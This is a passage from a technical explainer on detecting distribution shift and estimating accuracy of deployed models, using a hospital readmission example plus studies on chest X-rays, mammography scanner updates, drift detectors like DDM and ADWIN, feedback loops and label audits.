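| Mix of groups A and B | PSI | Largest KS gap | MMD² | Best old-or-new accuracy | Accuracy of the hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 92% |
| 90/10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 55% | 93.5% |
| 70/30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 55% | 90.5% |
| 50/50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 65% | 87.5% |

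A ten-point move in either direction gives the same KS gap, MMD and classifier accuracy, but the PSI is larger for the move that helps.

### Testing outputs and internal representations

An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and testing each one for changes would be nearly useless. Analysts therefore often test the model's outputs instead, or its internal representation, which is the list of numbers a neural network calculates just before it produces an output.

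Output tests have a firm basis when the change is a label shift. Take the diagnostic classifier from the first section, which flags 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of well ones. If a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, it flags

$$0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.1 + 0.8\pi$$

of them. When the disease goes from 10% to 20% of patients, the share of flags goes from 18% to 26%. Anyone who counts flags can work backwards to the new prevalence without a single label, as long as ill and well people still look the way they did. The method fails for a classifier that flags ill and well people at the same rate, since its share of flags is the same at any prevalence.

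Tests on a model's outputs can miss changes whose effects cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two shifts in a bank's customers, one that lowers the predicted risk and one that raises it, so the average prediction does not change. They advise banks to test the individual features as well. A test on yes/no answers also loses information. If the model's probability for many patients rises from 10% to 40% and the threshold is 50%, their answers do not change.

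Tests on internal representations can detect changes that don't affect the system's outputs. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the hospital is testing. Researchers have since measured how often these tests raise an alarm when the outputs haven't changed.

### What experiments have found

In the classic comparison of detection methods, Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a test set by adding noise, rotating or zooming, or making tiny changes designed to fool the model. They also created a label shift by removing some of the images of one class. They then tested each method on samples of 10 to 10,000 images, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

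| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Test on the model's predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | too costly |
| MMD after compression by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | too costly |

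Tests on the output probabilities detected shifts best, even when the shifts broke the assumption behind those tests. Many single tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. Both results surprised the researchers. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* has since reproduced the detection rates of the KS and MMD versions.

Detection rates differed greatly between types of shift, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 images, the output test found 97% of the strongest image changes but only 40% of cases where one class had become rarer. It missed most cases of faint noise even with 10,000 images. The hospital's problem is more like a class becoming rarer than an image being turned on its side.

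Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one, a model trained on photographs of objects taken from one side was just as accurate on photographs of the same objects taken from the other side. The other shift was between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a split that was supposed to be random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

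In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a model that checked for 14 conditions. They measured the model's performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it. AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but an MMD test on the images and outputs together detected the new kind of patient after a delay.

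The researchers then changed the mix of patients artificially, using 4,000 images in each sample. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. They first suspected that growth in a rare group is easier to detect, but an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients. The results also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once the increase reached 40%, but with 500 images it never did. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

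Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to data shift and that hospitals should monitor both. But if AUROC held steady through the pandemic, the alarm correctly indicated a change in the patients and would have been wrong as a warning that the model had become worse at ranking them. The alarm could still have been a useful reason to look closer, since the scores for individual conditions changed more than the average over all 14.

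In more recent comparisons, too, the best method depends on the change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) simulates a shift in every feature's average, and KS tests on single features did so well that specially trained detectors could not do significantly better. It also simulates changes only in the correlations between features, which single-feature tests cannot detect because each feature's own distribution stays the same. Singh reports that KS tests caught up to 90% of days with a shift in age, compared with 46% for an old-or-new classifier. Singh's figures need some caution because the KS test's false-alarm counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although the text reports that the correction reduced them substantially. The "uncorrected" test may already have included the correction.

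The most informative of the new experiments separates a detectable change from a harmful one by construction. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two public models that read chest X-rays. In the last step of such a model, the outputs $z$ depend on the internal representation $h$, here a list of 1,024 numbers, through fixed weights:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

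Because there are only 18 outputs, $h$ can move in many directions $\delta$ for which $W\delta = 0$, without changing $z$. The researchers made six such changes. MMD raised an alarm for all six when applied to the internal representation, but for none when applied to the outputs. The alarms were correct because the representation had changed, but no patient's result was different.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as dimming, blurring and rotating them, and gave each test 200 images. The representation test detected 97% of the changes and the output test 52%. Rabanser and colleagues' output test had similarly detected 51% with 200 images. They never tried the classifier's own internal representation, so the new results need not contradict the earlier success of output tests.

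The output test was more sensitive, however, in a further experiment in which the researchers used two other kinds of network and shifted the outputs directly. Of the six shifts, the output test detected all four of the larger ones and the representation test detected none. A hospital with the resources for both tests should therefore run both.

Badea and colleagues then tested whether the size of each signal could predict how much a model's Brier score would worsen under a new kind of change. The average movement in the output probabilities predicted this with about half the error of a simple guess based on the other kinds of change. Neither signal from the internal representation beat the guess. For losses in AUROC, the order was reversed, and an MMD signal from the representation did best. Calibration improved in 22 of 60 cases. These results come from artificial changes to images, and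 the two main models fell slightly short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. But the six exact changes rest on algebra, and they show that an alarm based on the representation can correctly detect a change in the data that has no bearing on the model's outputs.

### The scanner update that tripled recalls

Researchers in Scotland ran a commercial AI product called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 breast screening visits made in the NHS Grampian region between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score is above a threshold. The researchers used old images, so Mia's recommendations did not affect anyone's care.

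Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the vendor's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor used local data to set a higher threshold, which revealed a second problem. Mia's monthly recall rate had jumped on a different date for each of four mammography machines. Data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Although Mia itself had not changed, its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% afterwards.

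Counting the system's outputs was enough to find the fault. If recalls go from 10% to 30%, the PSI of the yes/no output is about 0.27, above even the banks' stricter limit. The staggered dates made the cause easy to find, because a change in the women would have affected all the machines at about the same time. The first radiologist to read each set of images served as a human control, recalling between 4% and 7% of women a month before the upgrade and between 3% and 8% after it. The new software's effect on the images therefore made little difference to human readers.

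Someone who watched only for missed cancers would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because a system that recalls more women tends to miss fewer cancers. But healthy women would have faced needless tests. The vendor's remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected.

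Rotalinti and colleagues classify this case as covariate drift caused by a change in measurement. The images had changed though the women were much the same, and a score of 0.3 no longer meant the same thing. A test on the inputs cannot distinguish this kind of change from a change in the people being measured. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. When a new lender checks the credit of everyone in the market, every customer has one more enquiry on file and the scorecard rates them as riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

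Later work suggests that the Scottish result was not an isolated case. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, a distribution shift again led the team to reset the system's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Before NHS Grampian later tried a newer version of Mia in live screening, the team tuned and validated the thresholds on local data, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

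Developers can also reduce the problem by taking account of scanner software when they assemble training images, as *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* recommends. In the paper's collection of some 40,000 mammography studies, versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the software from the Scottish case account for only 1.8% and 2.5% of the studies. A model could perform well on the whole collection and still perform poorly on images from either version.

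A new threshold will not always be enough. *Shift Happens*, by Halamka and Cerrato, describes a vendor's stroke detector that the Mayo Clinic tried on brain scans from ten patients known to have had a stroke. It detected the stroke in only one of them. The clinic's physicists had cut the radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard, which made the images noisier than any the detector had been trained on. Every scan had this extra noise, so comparing the clinic's scans with the vendor's training images would probably have revealed the mismatch before anyone tried the detector on a patient.

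## Detecting changes in which answer is right

The home visits in the hospital example cut the model's accuracy in group A from 95% to 90%, and overall accuracy from 92% to 88%, without changing which patients go home. No test that only compares records, outputs or internal representations with the baseline can detect this drop, as a short proof shows.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Imagine the same month twice, once without home visits and once with them.

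1. The same patients go home in both versions, so the model receives the same records.
2. The model is frozen, so it gives the same outputs, with the same confidence scores and internal representations.
3. A monitor without labels calculates its result from the records and outputs alone, so it gets the same result in both versions.
4. The monitor therefore raises an alarm in both versions or in neither.

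The two months differ only in their labels, which the monitor doesn't have, so it gives the same result for both. It either raises a false alarm in the month without home visits or misses the shift in the month with them.

No two real months contain exactly the same patients, but the argument still holds if the patients come from the same population. The monitor then has the same chance of raising an alarm in each month. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, it also gives an alarm in 5% of months with home visits, which is no better than picking months at random. The general rule is

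$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{shift}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift}) \le TV,$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any event in the monitor's data. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, $TV$ is zero. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a result of this form for models that rank company shares. Its proof covers any score that estimates the model's error from the inputs, however an analyst combines the scores. Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's own confidence therefore fail under this kind of shift too.

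*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports simulations of pure concept shift in two domains, in which every label-free measure tested changed by exactly zero. The theory allows no other result, so this checks the software more than the theory. The paper also cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which label-free detectors missed changes in the outcomes unless the inputs also changed.

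### Assumptions that weaken the result

The proof applies to concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, but many real ones also change the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* uses the term "mixture drift" for a change in both the inputs and the right answers, which a monitor without labels can detect. According to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024), practitioners who lack labels typically run tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the features and predictions, and treat any drift as a sign of concept shift.

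The paper gives the example of a model that uses a customer's age and recent page visits to predict whether the customer will leave. If a competitor cuts its prices, the proxy works when customers visit fewer pages before they leave, but not when they browse as usual and then leave.

An analyst can also assume that the change is a pure label shift and use the share of flags alone to work out the new probability of disease for every input.

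Another approach assumes that the old labels still hold. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed change on baseline cases with known labels, then measure the model's performance on the result. They separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the features, because the two can produce the same shift in the data but affect the model differently. This separation generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which combined real datasets with simulated faults. After the neighbouring hospital closes, the hospital could use the same idea by reweighting its 1,000 test patients to a 50/50 mix, and it would correctly estimate an accuracy of 87.5%. After the home visits begin, however, the method would still give 92%, because the test labels date from before the visits.

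Early or partial labels help more. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes using outcomes from part of the forecast period. After a week, the hospital knows which patients have already come back. If the home visits prevent early and late returns in similar proportions, the first week's figures will show the change about three weeks before the full labels arrive. The hospital could also ask its managers to tell whoever monitors the model when care changes. A dated note that home visits have begun would be more informative than any test on the inputs.

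### Comparing errors among similar cases

Once labels arrive, the hospital can compare error rates. Either kind of shift could raise the overall rate, so the hospital should compare rates among similar patients. In the test, the model made 40 errors on 800 group A patients. In a month with home visits, it makes about 80 errors on 800 group A patients, a rise from 5% to 10%. Chance would rarely make the two rates differ by more than about two points. After the neighbouring hospital closes, by contrast, neither group's error rate changes.

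The comparison is weaker in small groups. With 200 patients in each sample, group B's error rate can change nearly eight points by chance, so a five-point rise could easily go unnoticed.

Detecting such a change also depends on which patients count as similar. If group A patients became older and the model did worse on older patients, the error rate in group A would rise even though the right answer had not changed for any patient. Dividing group A by age would solve this, but each subgroup would have fewer patients.

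Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use the data to identify the groups. They train one predictor on old labelled cases and another on new ones, giving most weight to the kinds of case that are common in both sets. A small decision tree then finds the cases on which the two predictors disagree most. When they compared income predictions for California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out people with a college education in business and educational jobs. An analyst with a limited budget for labels could label cases from that group first.

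### The Drift Detection Method

Monthly comparisons can't raise an alarm before the end of the month. The Drift Detection Method, which dates from 2004, updates the error rate after every labelled case. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat each answer as right or wrong, like the toss of a weighted coin. After $i$ cases with an error rate of $p_i$, the standard deviation of that rate is

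$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The method stores the values of $p$ and $s$ from the point at which their sum was lowest, as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It then applies two rules:

- **Warning** when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$. The system begins to store new cases.
- **Drift** when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The system trains a new model on the cases stored since the warning.

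If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the hospital starts the count with its 1,000 test patients, of whom the model got 80 wrong. Then $p_{\min} = 0.08$ and $s_{\min} = \sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92/1000} = 0.0086$. The warning level is 0.08 + 0.0172 = 0.0972, and the drift level is 0.08 + 0.0257 = 0.1057.

Home visits now raise the error rate to 12%. After 300 more patients, the model has made about 116 errors on 1,300 patients in total, so $p$ is 0.0892 and $s$ is 0.0079. Their sum is 0.0971, just below the warning threshold, which is reached with the next patient or so. The drift alarm comes about 900 patients after the change, when the running error rate is 9.9%. At 1,000 patients a month, that takes nearly four weeks, and the hospital may wait another thirty days for the labels.

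The running average causes much of this detection delay because it mixes new errors with old successes. If the model had already handled 10,000 patients with an 8% error rate, the drift alarm would need about 1,600 new patients to go off instead of 900. So the method detects changes more slowly the longer a system has been stable.

The hospital can shorten the delay by running the method on group A alone. If the count starts at 40 errors in 800 cases and the error rate rises to 10%, the alarm comes after about 370 group A patients, or 470 patients overall, which is roughly half the delay with the overall count. Monitoring group A alone also avoids the drift alarm that the neighbouring hospital's closure would trigger in the overall count.

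A lucky start can also cause a false alarm. If the hospital began from zero instead of from its test results, the model would have an 8% chance of being right about all of the first 30 patients. In that case, both stored values would be zero, and the method would treat the first error as drift. Gama and colleagues equate the drift level with 99% confidence, but that figure applies to a single check, and the method checks after every case. Alarm rules designed for continuous testing account for repeated checks.

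Gama and colleagues tested the method with three learning algorithms on eight artificial datasets. In one of the most favourable cases, a neural network ended with an error rate of 35.1% without the method and 0.2% with it. On four of the eight datasets, a simple linear model did no better with the method, or slightly worse. In most of the datasets, the rule for the right answer was reversed or replaced outright, which is much easier to detect than a fall from 95% to 90% in one group.

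They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market to predict price movements. On the last day of data, a model trained on the recent cases the method chose had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on everything. An exhaustive search for the best starting date, which used the test answers, did no better. On census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist, the method raised no alarm. These experiments mainly show that the method picks good data for retraining, and they measure detection delay only indirectly.

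### The adaptive window of ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", deals with the problem of old successes by discarding them. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. The algorithm keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and adds each new result to it. It then tries different ways of cutting the window into an older part with $n_0$ cases and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two error rates differ by more than

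$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1}, \qquad n = n_0+n_1,$$

ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a false cut at each step.

ADWIN's window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when the rate changes, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. After ADWIN cuts the window, the start of the remaining window gives a rough date for the change, which the hospital can compare with its record of events. ADWIN also responds to falls in the error rate, which the Drift Detection Method ignores.

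This guarantee makes ADWIN slow to detect small changes. With $\delta$ at 5% and 10,000 old cases with an 8% error rate, it needs about 8,000 new cases with a 12% error rate before it cuts the window, which would take the hospital eight months. With only 1,000 old cases, it would never respond to a rise this small, since $m$ cannot exceed 1,000 and the error rates would have to differ by almost nine points. A long stable history thus helps ADWIN respond sooner, whereas it slows the Drift Detection Method. The formula assumes the largest possible variance, which occurs when half of all answers are wrong. Bifet and Gavaldà's practical version uses the variance observed in the window and needs far fewer cases when errors are rare.

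To save memory, ADWIN summarises older results in blocks and tries cuts only between blocks. Pears and Sakthithasan report that their detector, which keeps a random sample of past cases, needs much less computation than ADWIN. In their experiments, it also gave fewer false detections and found real changes about as well.

### When the error rate misleads

Both methods track the current model's error rate, but a rise in that rate does not always mean the model should be retrained. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and can stay the same while the best possible model changes.

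Suppose patients with a certain record used to return 10% of the time and now return 30% of the time. The model outputs "no" for them, so its error rate on these patients has tripled. But "no" is still the best answer, and a new yes/no model with the same inputs would give it too.

In the reverse case, two equally common kinds of record each have a 40% chance of return. The model outputs "no" for both and is wrong 40% of the time. If the chances change to 20% and 60%, the model is still wrong 40% of the time, so a monitor that pools the two kinds of record detects no change. A new model could output "no" for the first kind and "yes" for the second, and be wrong only 30% of the time.

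Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues also prove that the best model changes exactly when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, provided the model outputs probabilities, is flexible enough to fit any pattern, and is scored by squared error. If the model is less flexible, data shift alone can change which model is best. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship fits best where most of the cases are, so the best line changes when the cases move. Data shift cannot have this effect on decision trees or nearest-neighbour models.

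In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues conclude that methods based on a model's losses are generally unsuitable for monitoring. That is fair if the purpose of monitoring is to learn whether the world has changed. But a hospital that wants to know whether its model is still above 90% accuracy needs the error rate anyway, and it can also compare similar cases to look for changes that cancel out in the error rate.

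### Dividing a loss between data shift and concept shift

Both kinds of shift may happen at once. Suppose the neighbouring hospital closes, which moves the mix to 50/50, and home visits reduce accuracy in group A to 90%. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%, down 7 points from 92%. The hospital wants to know how much of the drop comes from each cause, since more training data from group B might help with the change in mix but would not help with the effect of home visits.

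If an analyst changes the patient mix first, accuracy falls from 92% to 87.5%, and adding the home visits lowers it to 85%. The mix then accounts for 4.5 points of the drop and the concept shift for 2.5. If the analyst starts with the home visits, accuracy falls to 88% and then to 85%, so the concept shift accounts for 4 points and the mix for 3. The home visits lower accuracy in group A by five points either way, but group A is 50% of the patients in the first calculation and 80% in the second. There is no arithmetical reason to prefer either order.

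Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing error rates on a shared mix of cases. Their method also deals with a practical difficulty. If some kind of patient appears only in the new data, no old error rate exists for comparison, so the shared mix gives most weight to patients who are common in both periods. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the shares of input $x$ at baseline and now, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on it. The shared mix $S$ gives each input a weight in proportion to

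$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The rise in the error rate then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{baseline mix to shared mix}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{shared mix to current mix}}$$

where $E_P$, $E_S$ and $E_Q$ are averages over the baseline, shared and current mixes. For the hospital, the shared mix is 68% group A and 32% group B. The three parts come to 1.8, 3.4 and 1.8 points, so data shift accounts for 3.6 points and concept shift for 3.4.

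Cai and colleagues mention other reasonable formulas for the shared mix. One takes the smaller of the two shares for each input, which narrowly reverses the ranking:

| Method | Data shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Change the answers first | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Shared mix, main formula | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Shared mix, smaller share | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |

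The choice of formula made little difference to the conclusions in their own experiments. It also makes little difference here if the hospital reads both results as "about half each" and doesn't ask which cause is larger.

When records have many features, analysts can't list the share of each kind. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, then give more weight to records it can't confidently place in either period. Their method requires labels from both periods, but fewer new ones than training a replacement model would.

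The researchers tested the method on census data, using a model that predicted whether people had jobs. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where it was correct for 70% of people, but it was correct for only 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of this loss to concept shift. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The missing feature had made a difference in education between the two populations look like a change in which answer was right, and collecting that feature was cheaper than collecting a new training set.

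In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method correctly attributed the loss to data shift, and giving older people more weight in training raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting was impossible, but adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

A third experiment used satellite images to test a training method that makes the model represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the loss from data shift as intended, but the loss from concept shift grew and the model did no better overall.

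### Which kind dominates in practice

Liu and colleagues applied this division to tables of census, taxi and traffic-accident data. They examined 169 pairs of populations between which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. In their detailed results, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs, although their introduction gives 80%. A model trained on taxi journeys in New York lost 16.1 points in Bogotá, all of it from concept shift. They suggest that missing features are the likely explanation, since a census record omits much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph usually shows enough to identify the object in it.

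*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; expanded version last revised August 2025) covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Concept shift is still the most common kind, and training methods designed to withstand shifts do no better than ordinary ones.

The main weakness of this evidence for anyone monitoring a deployed system is that nearly all the pairs compare different places. The 2023 study's one comparison over time used census data on public health insurance from 2010 and 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of the loss came from concept shift. Neither this comparison nor the headline figure establishes whether drift over time is mostly data shift or mostly concept shift. Concept shift accounted for more than 60% of the loss in 70% of the pairs, but the headline figure also includes about 17% in which its share was between half and 60%. As the hospital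 example shows, a different way of dividing the loss could reverse results that close.

### Why the right answer changes

Dividing a performance loss into parts doesn't show what caused it. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that investigators first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the population or in measurement, and finally review how staff assign labels. They describe this as a way to rank likely causes, and they consider attributing an exact share of the loss to each cause an open problem.

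Sometimes the patients are the same and the definition is new. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and a new threshold would change which patients count as diabetic overnight. A change of coding system can do the same. A model built on diagnoses from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases may give different results in a hospital that uses the tenth, because some definitions differ. (Rotalinti and colleagues also include changes to the model's own decision threshold, but those change the output and leave the right answer alone.)

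Changes of definition are the easiest to handle because they have a known date and the old records often contain what staff need to apply the new rule. If the hospital decided that an emergency return counts only when the patient stays overnight, it could relabel its 1,000 test patients and measure the model's new accuracy the same day.

Inconsistent labelling is harder to find because nobody introduces it deliberately. Software that extracts labels from radiology reports can misread vague wording, particularly when identifying reports with no finding. A new reporting style could therefore change the labels even if the patients and official definitions stayed the same.

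Adversaries deliberately change which answer is right for a given input. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* gives the example of spammers, who devise new ways to get past filters and so change which features indicate spam. If spammers begin to imitate invoices, a message that looks like an invoice is more likely to be spam than before. Adversaries also have a reason to keep the inputs looking normal, so a monitor without labels is least useful against those most determined to defeat the system.

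### Feedback from the model's own use

A model can also change the answers it predicts. Suppose nurses telephone every patient the hospital model flags, and their advice prevents 20 returns among 1,000 patients. Those 20 flags would have been correct, but the records now count them as errors. Recorded errors rise from 80 to 100, and accuracy falls to 90%. One more prevented return would take accuracy below the model's tolerance, even though the hospital bought the model to help prevent returns.

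Retraining can make this false loss real. A new model would learn from the records that patients like those 20 stay well, and would stop flagging them. Nurses would then no longer call these patients, who would start coming back.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan simulated this kind of feedback in intensive care in 2023. They used data from 130,000 admissions to two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios:

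| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a model that predicts death | The model that predicts death loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

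Lower specificity means more false alarms about patients who were not going to die. In the first scenario, doctors act on the predictions and save some patients, whose records then show severe illness followed by survival. A model retrained on these records learns a weaker link between signs of severe illness and death. In the second scenario, the models predict different outcomes, but one outcome can lead to the other. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of sepsis, which may lead to death. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis therefore also changes the data for any later model that predicts death. When two models run together, doctors who act on one prediction may make the other out of date before anyone reads it.

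The wide ranges are a reason for caution. Researchers running this kind of simulation have to assume how often doctors follow a prediction and how much good that does, and a model that doctors ignore would cause no feedback. The simulation shows that routine retraining can do harm under plausible conditions, but how much harm it does in a particular hospital depends on how staff use the predictions.

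Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating plans at each site before using them. They also want health systems to track which patients' care a prediction has influenced, because most proposed remedies need that information. The hospital could then exclude the flagged patients whom nurses had called and measure accuracy on the rest. That measurement is biased too if nurses call only some flagged patients, since they will probably call the sickest first. Withholding calls from a few flagged patients chosen at random would remove the bias, but some of them would return with emergencies that a call could have prevented.

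Rotalinti and colleagues point out that feedback can produce every kind of shift at once. When a sepsis model prompts early treatment, it may change patients' measurements, the tests doctors order, and how both relate to the diagnosis.

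## Estimating how often outputs are correct when labels come late

Checking a random sample of a model's outputs is the most dependable way to find out how often it is right. The hospital would pick patients at random on the day they go home, wait thirty days, and then check which came back as emergencies. Each label takes a clerk some time because the patient may have gone to a different hospital.

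The size of the sample depends on the smallest fall worth detecting. If $p_0$ is the accuracy at baseline and $p_1$ is the lower accuracy that the audit should detect, the usual formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when accuracy has not changed. The 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a fall to $p_1$. Detecting a fall from 92% to the 90% tolerance takes about 1,220 labelled cases. A fall to 88%, as when the home visits begin, can be detected with about 325, but a fall to 91% needs about 4,700.

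An operator who can label 50 cases a day would have 1,220 in 25 days. The hospital sends home only about 33 patients a day, so it would have to label every patient discharged over 37 days, then wait another 30 days for the last labels. By then the model could have been at the edge of its tolerance for over two months.

The formula also treats the 92% as exact, although it comes from 1,000 test patients. If the auditor allows for that uncertainty, the chance of detecting a two-point fall cannot exceed about 75%, however many new labels the clerks collect. Comparing the audit with the fixed tolerance of 90% avoids this problem. With the same error rates, the auditor needs about 1,300 cases to show that a model with a true accuracy of 92% is above 90%. This test puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep using the model, since a small audit will usually fail to show that the model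 meets the tolerance.

Sampling more heavily from group B helps a little, because the model's results there vary more. The most efficient audit draws 31% of its cases from group B, weights the two groups by their real shares afterwards, and needs about 12% fewer labels. The auditor should not let doctors choose the cases, because they will tend to pick puzzling ones, and the model's accuracy on those is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

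### Labels that arrive late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in insurance claims it can last years. Payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more before evaluating it.

For the same system, some outcomes are known sooner than others. For a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American medical records software company, *Validation is not enough* gives a delay of days to weeks for sepsis labels, which depend on coding and chart review. Transfers to intensive care appear within hours or days, but they also depend on hospital policy. A monitor that uses transfers as a substitute for the labels could therefore report a change in the model when only the policy has changed.

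Analysts can also go wrong by using labels before they are all in. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test patients came back. The model flagged 80 of them and missed 20, and it also flagged 60 patients who stayed well. Ten days after another 1,000 similar patients go home, half of the returns have happened. If an analyst counts only patients whose label is final, those are the 50 who have returned, and the model was right about 40 of them, or 80%. If the analyst instead counts everyone else as having stayed well, 100 flags are counted as wrong and ten returns as missed. Accuracy then appears to be 89%, below the tolerance, although nothing has changed. The hospital can avoid both mistakes by comparing ten-day figures with ten-day figures from the test.

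### Labels that exist only for some cases

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. The hospital would have the same problem if its clerks looked up only the patients the model had flagged. Of those 140 patients, 80 came back, so the model's measured accuracy would be 57%. Its sensitivity, the share of returning patients that it flags, would appear to be 100%, because the data would leave out the 20 patients who came back without being flagged.

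The remedy is to check some unflagged patients as well and to weight every checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an error, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that a clerk checks the case, then

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i},$$

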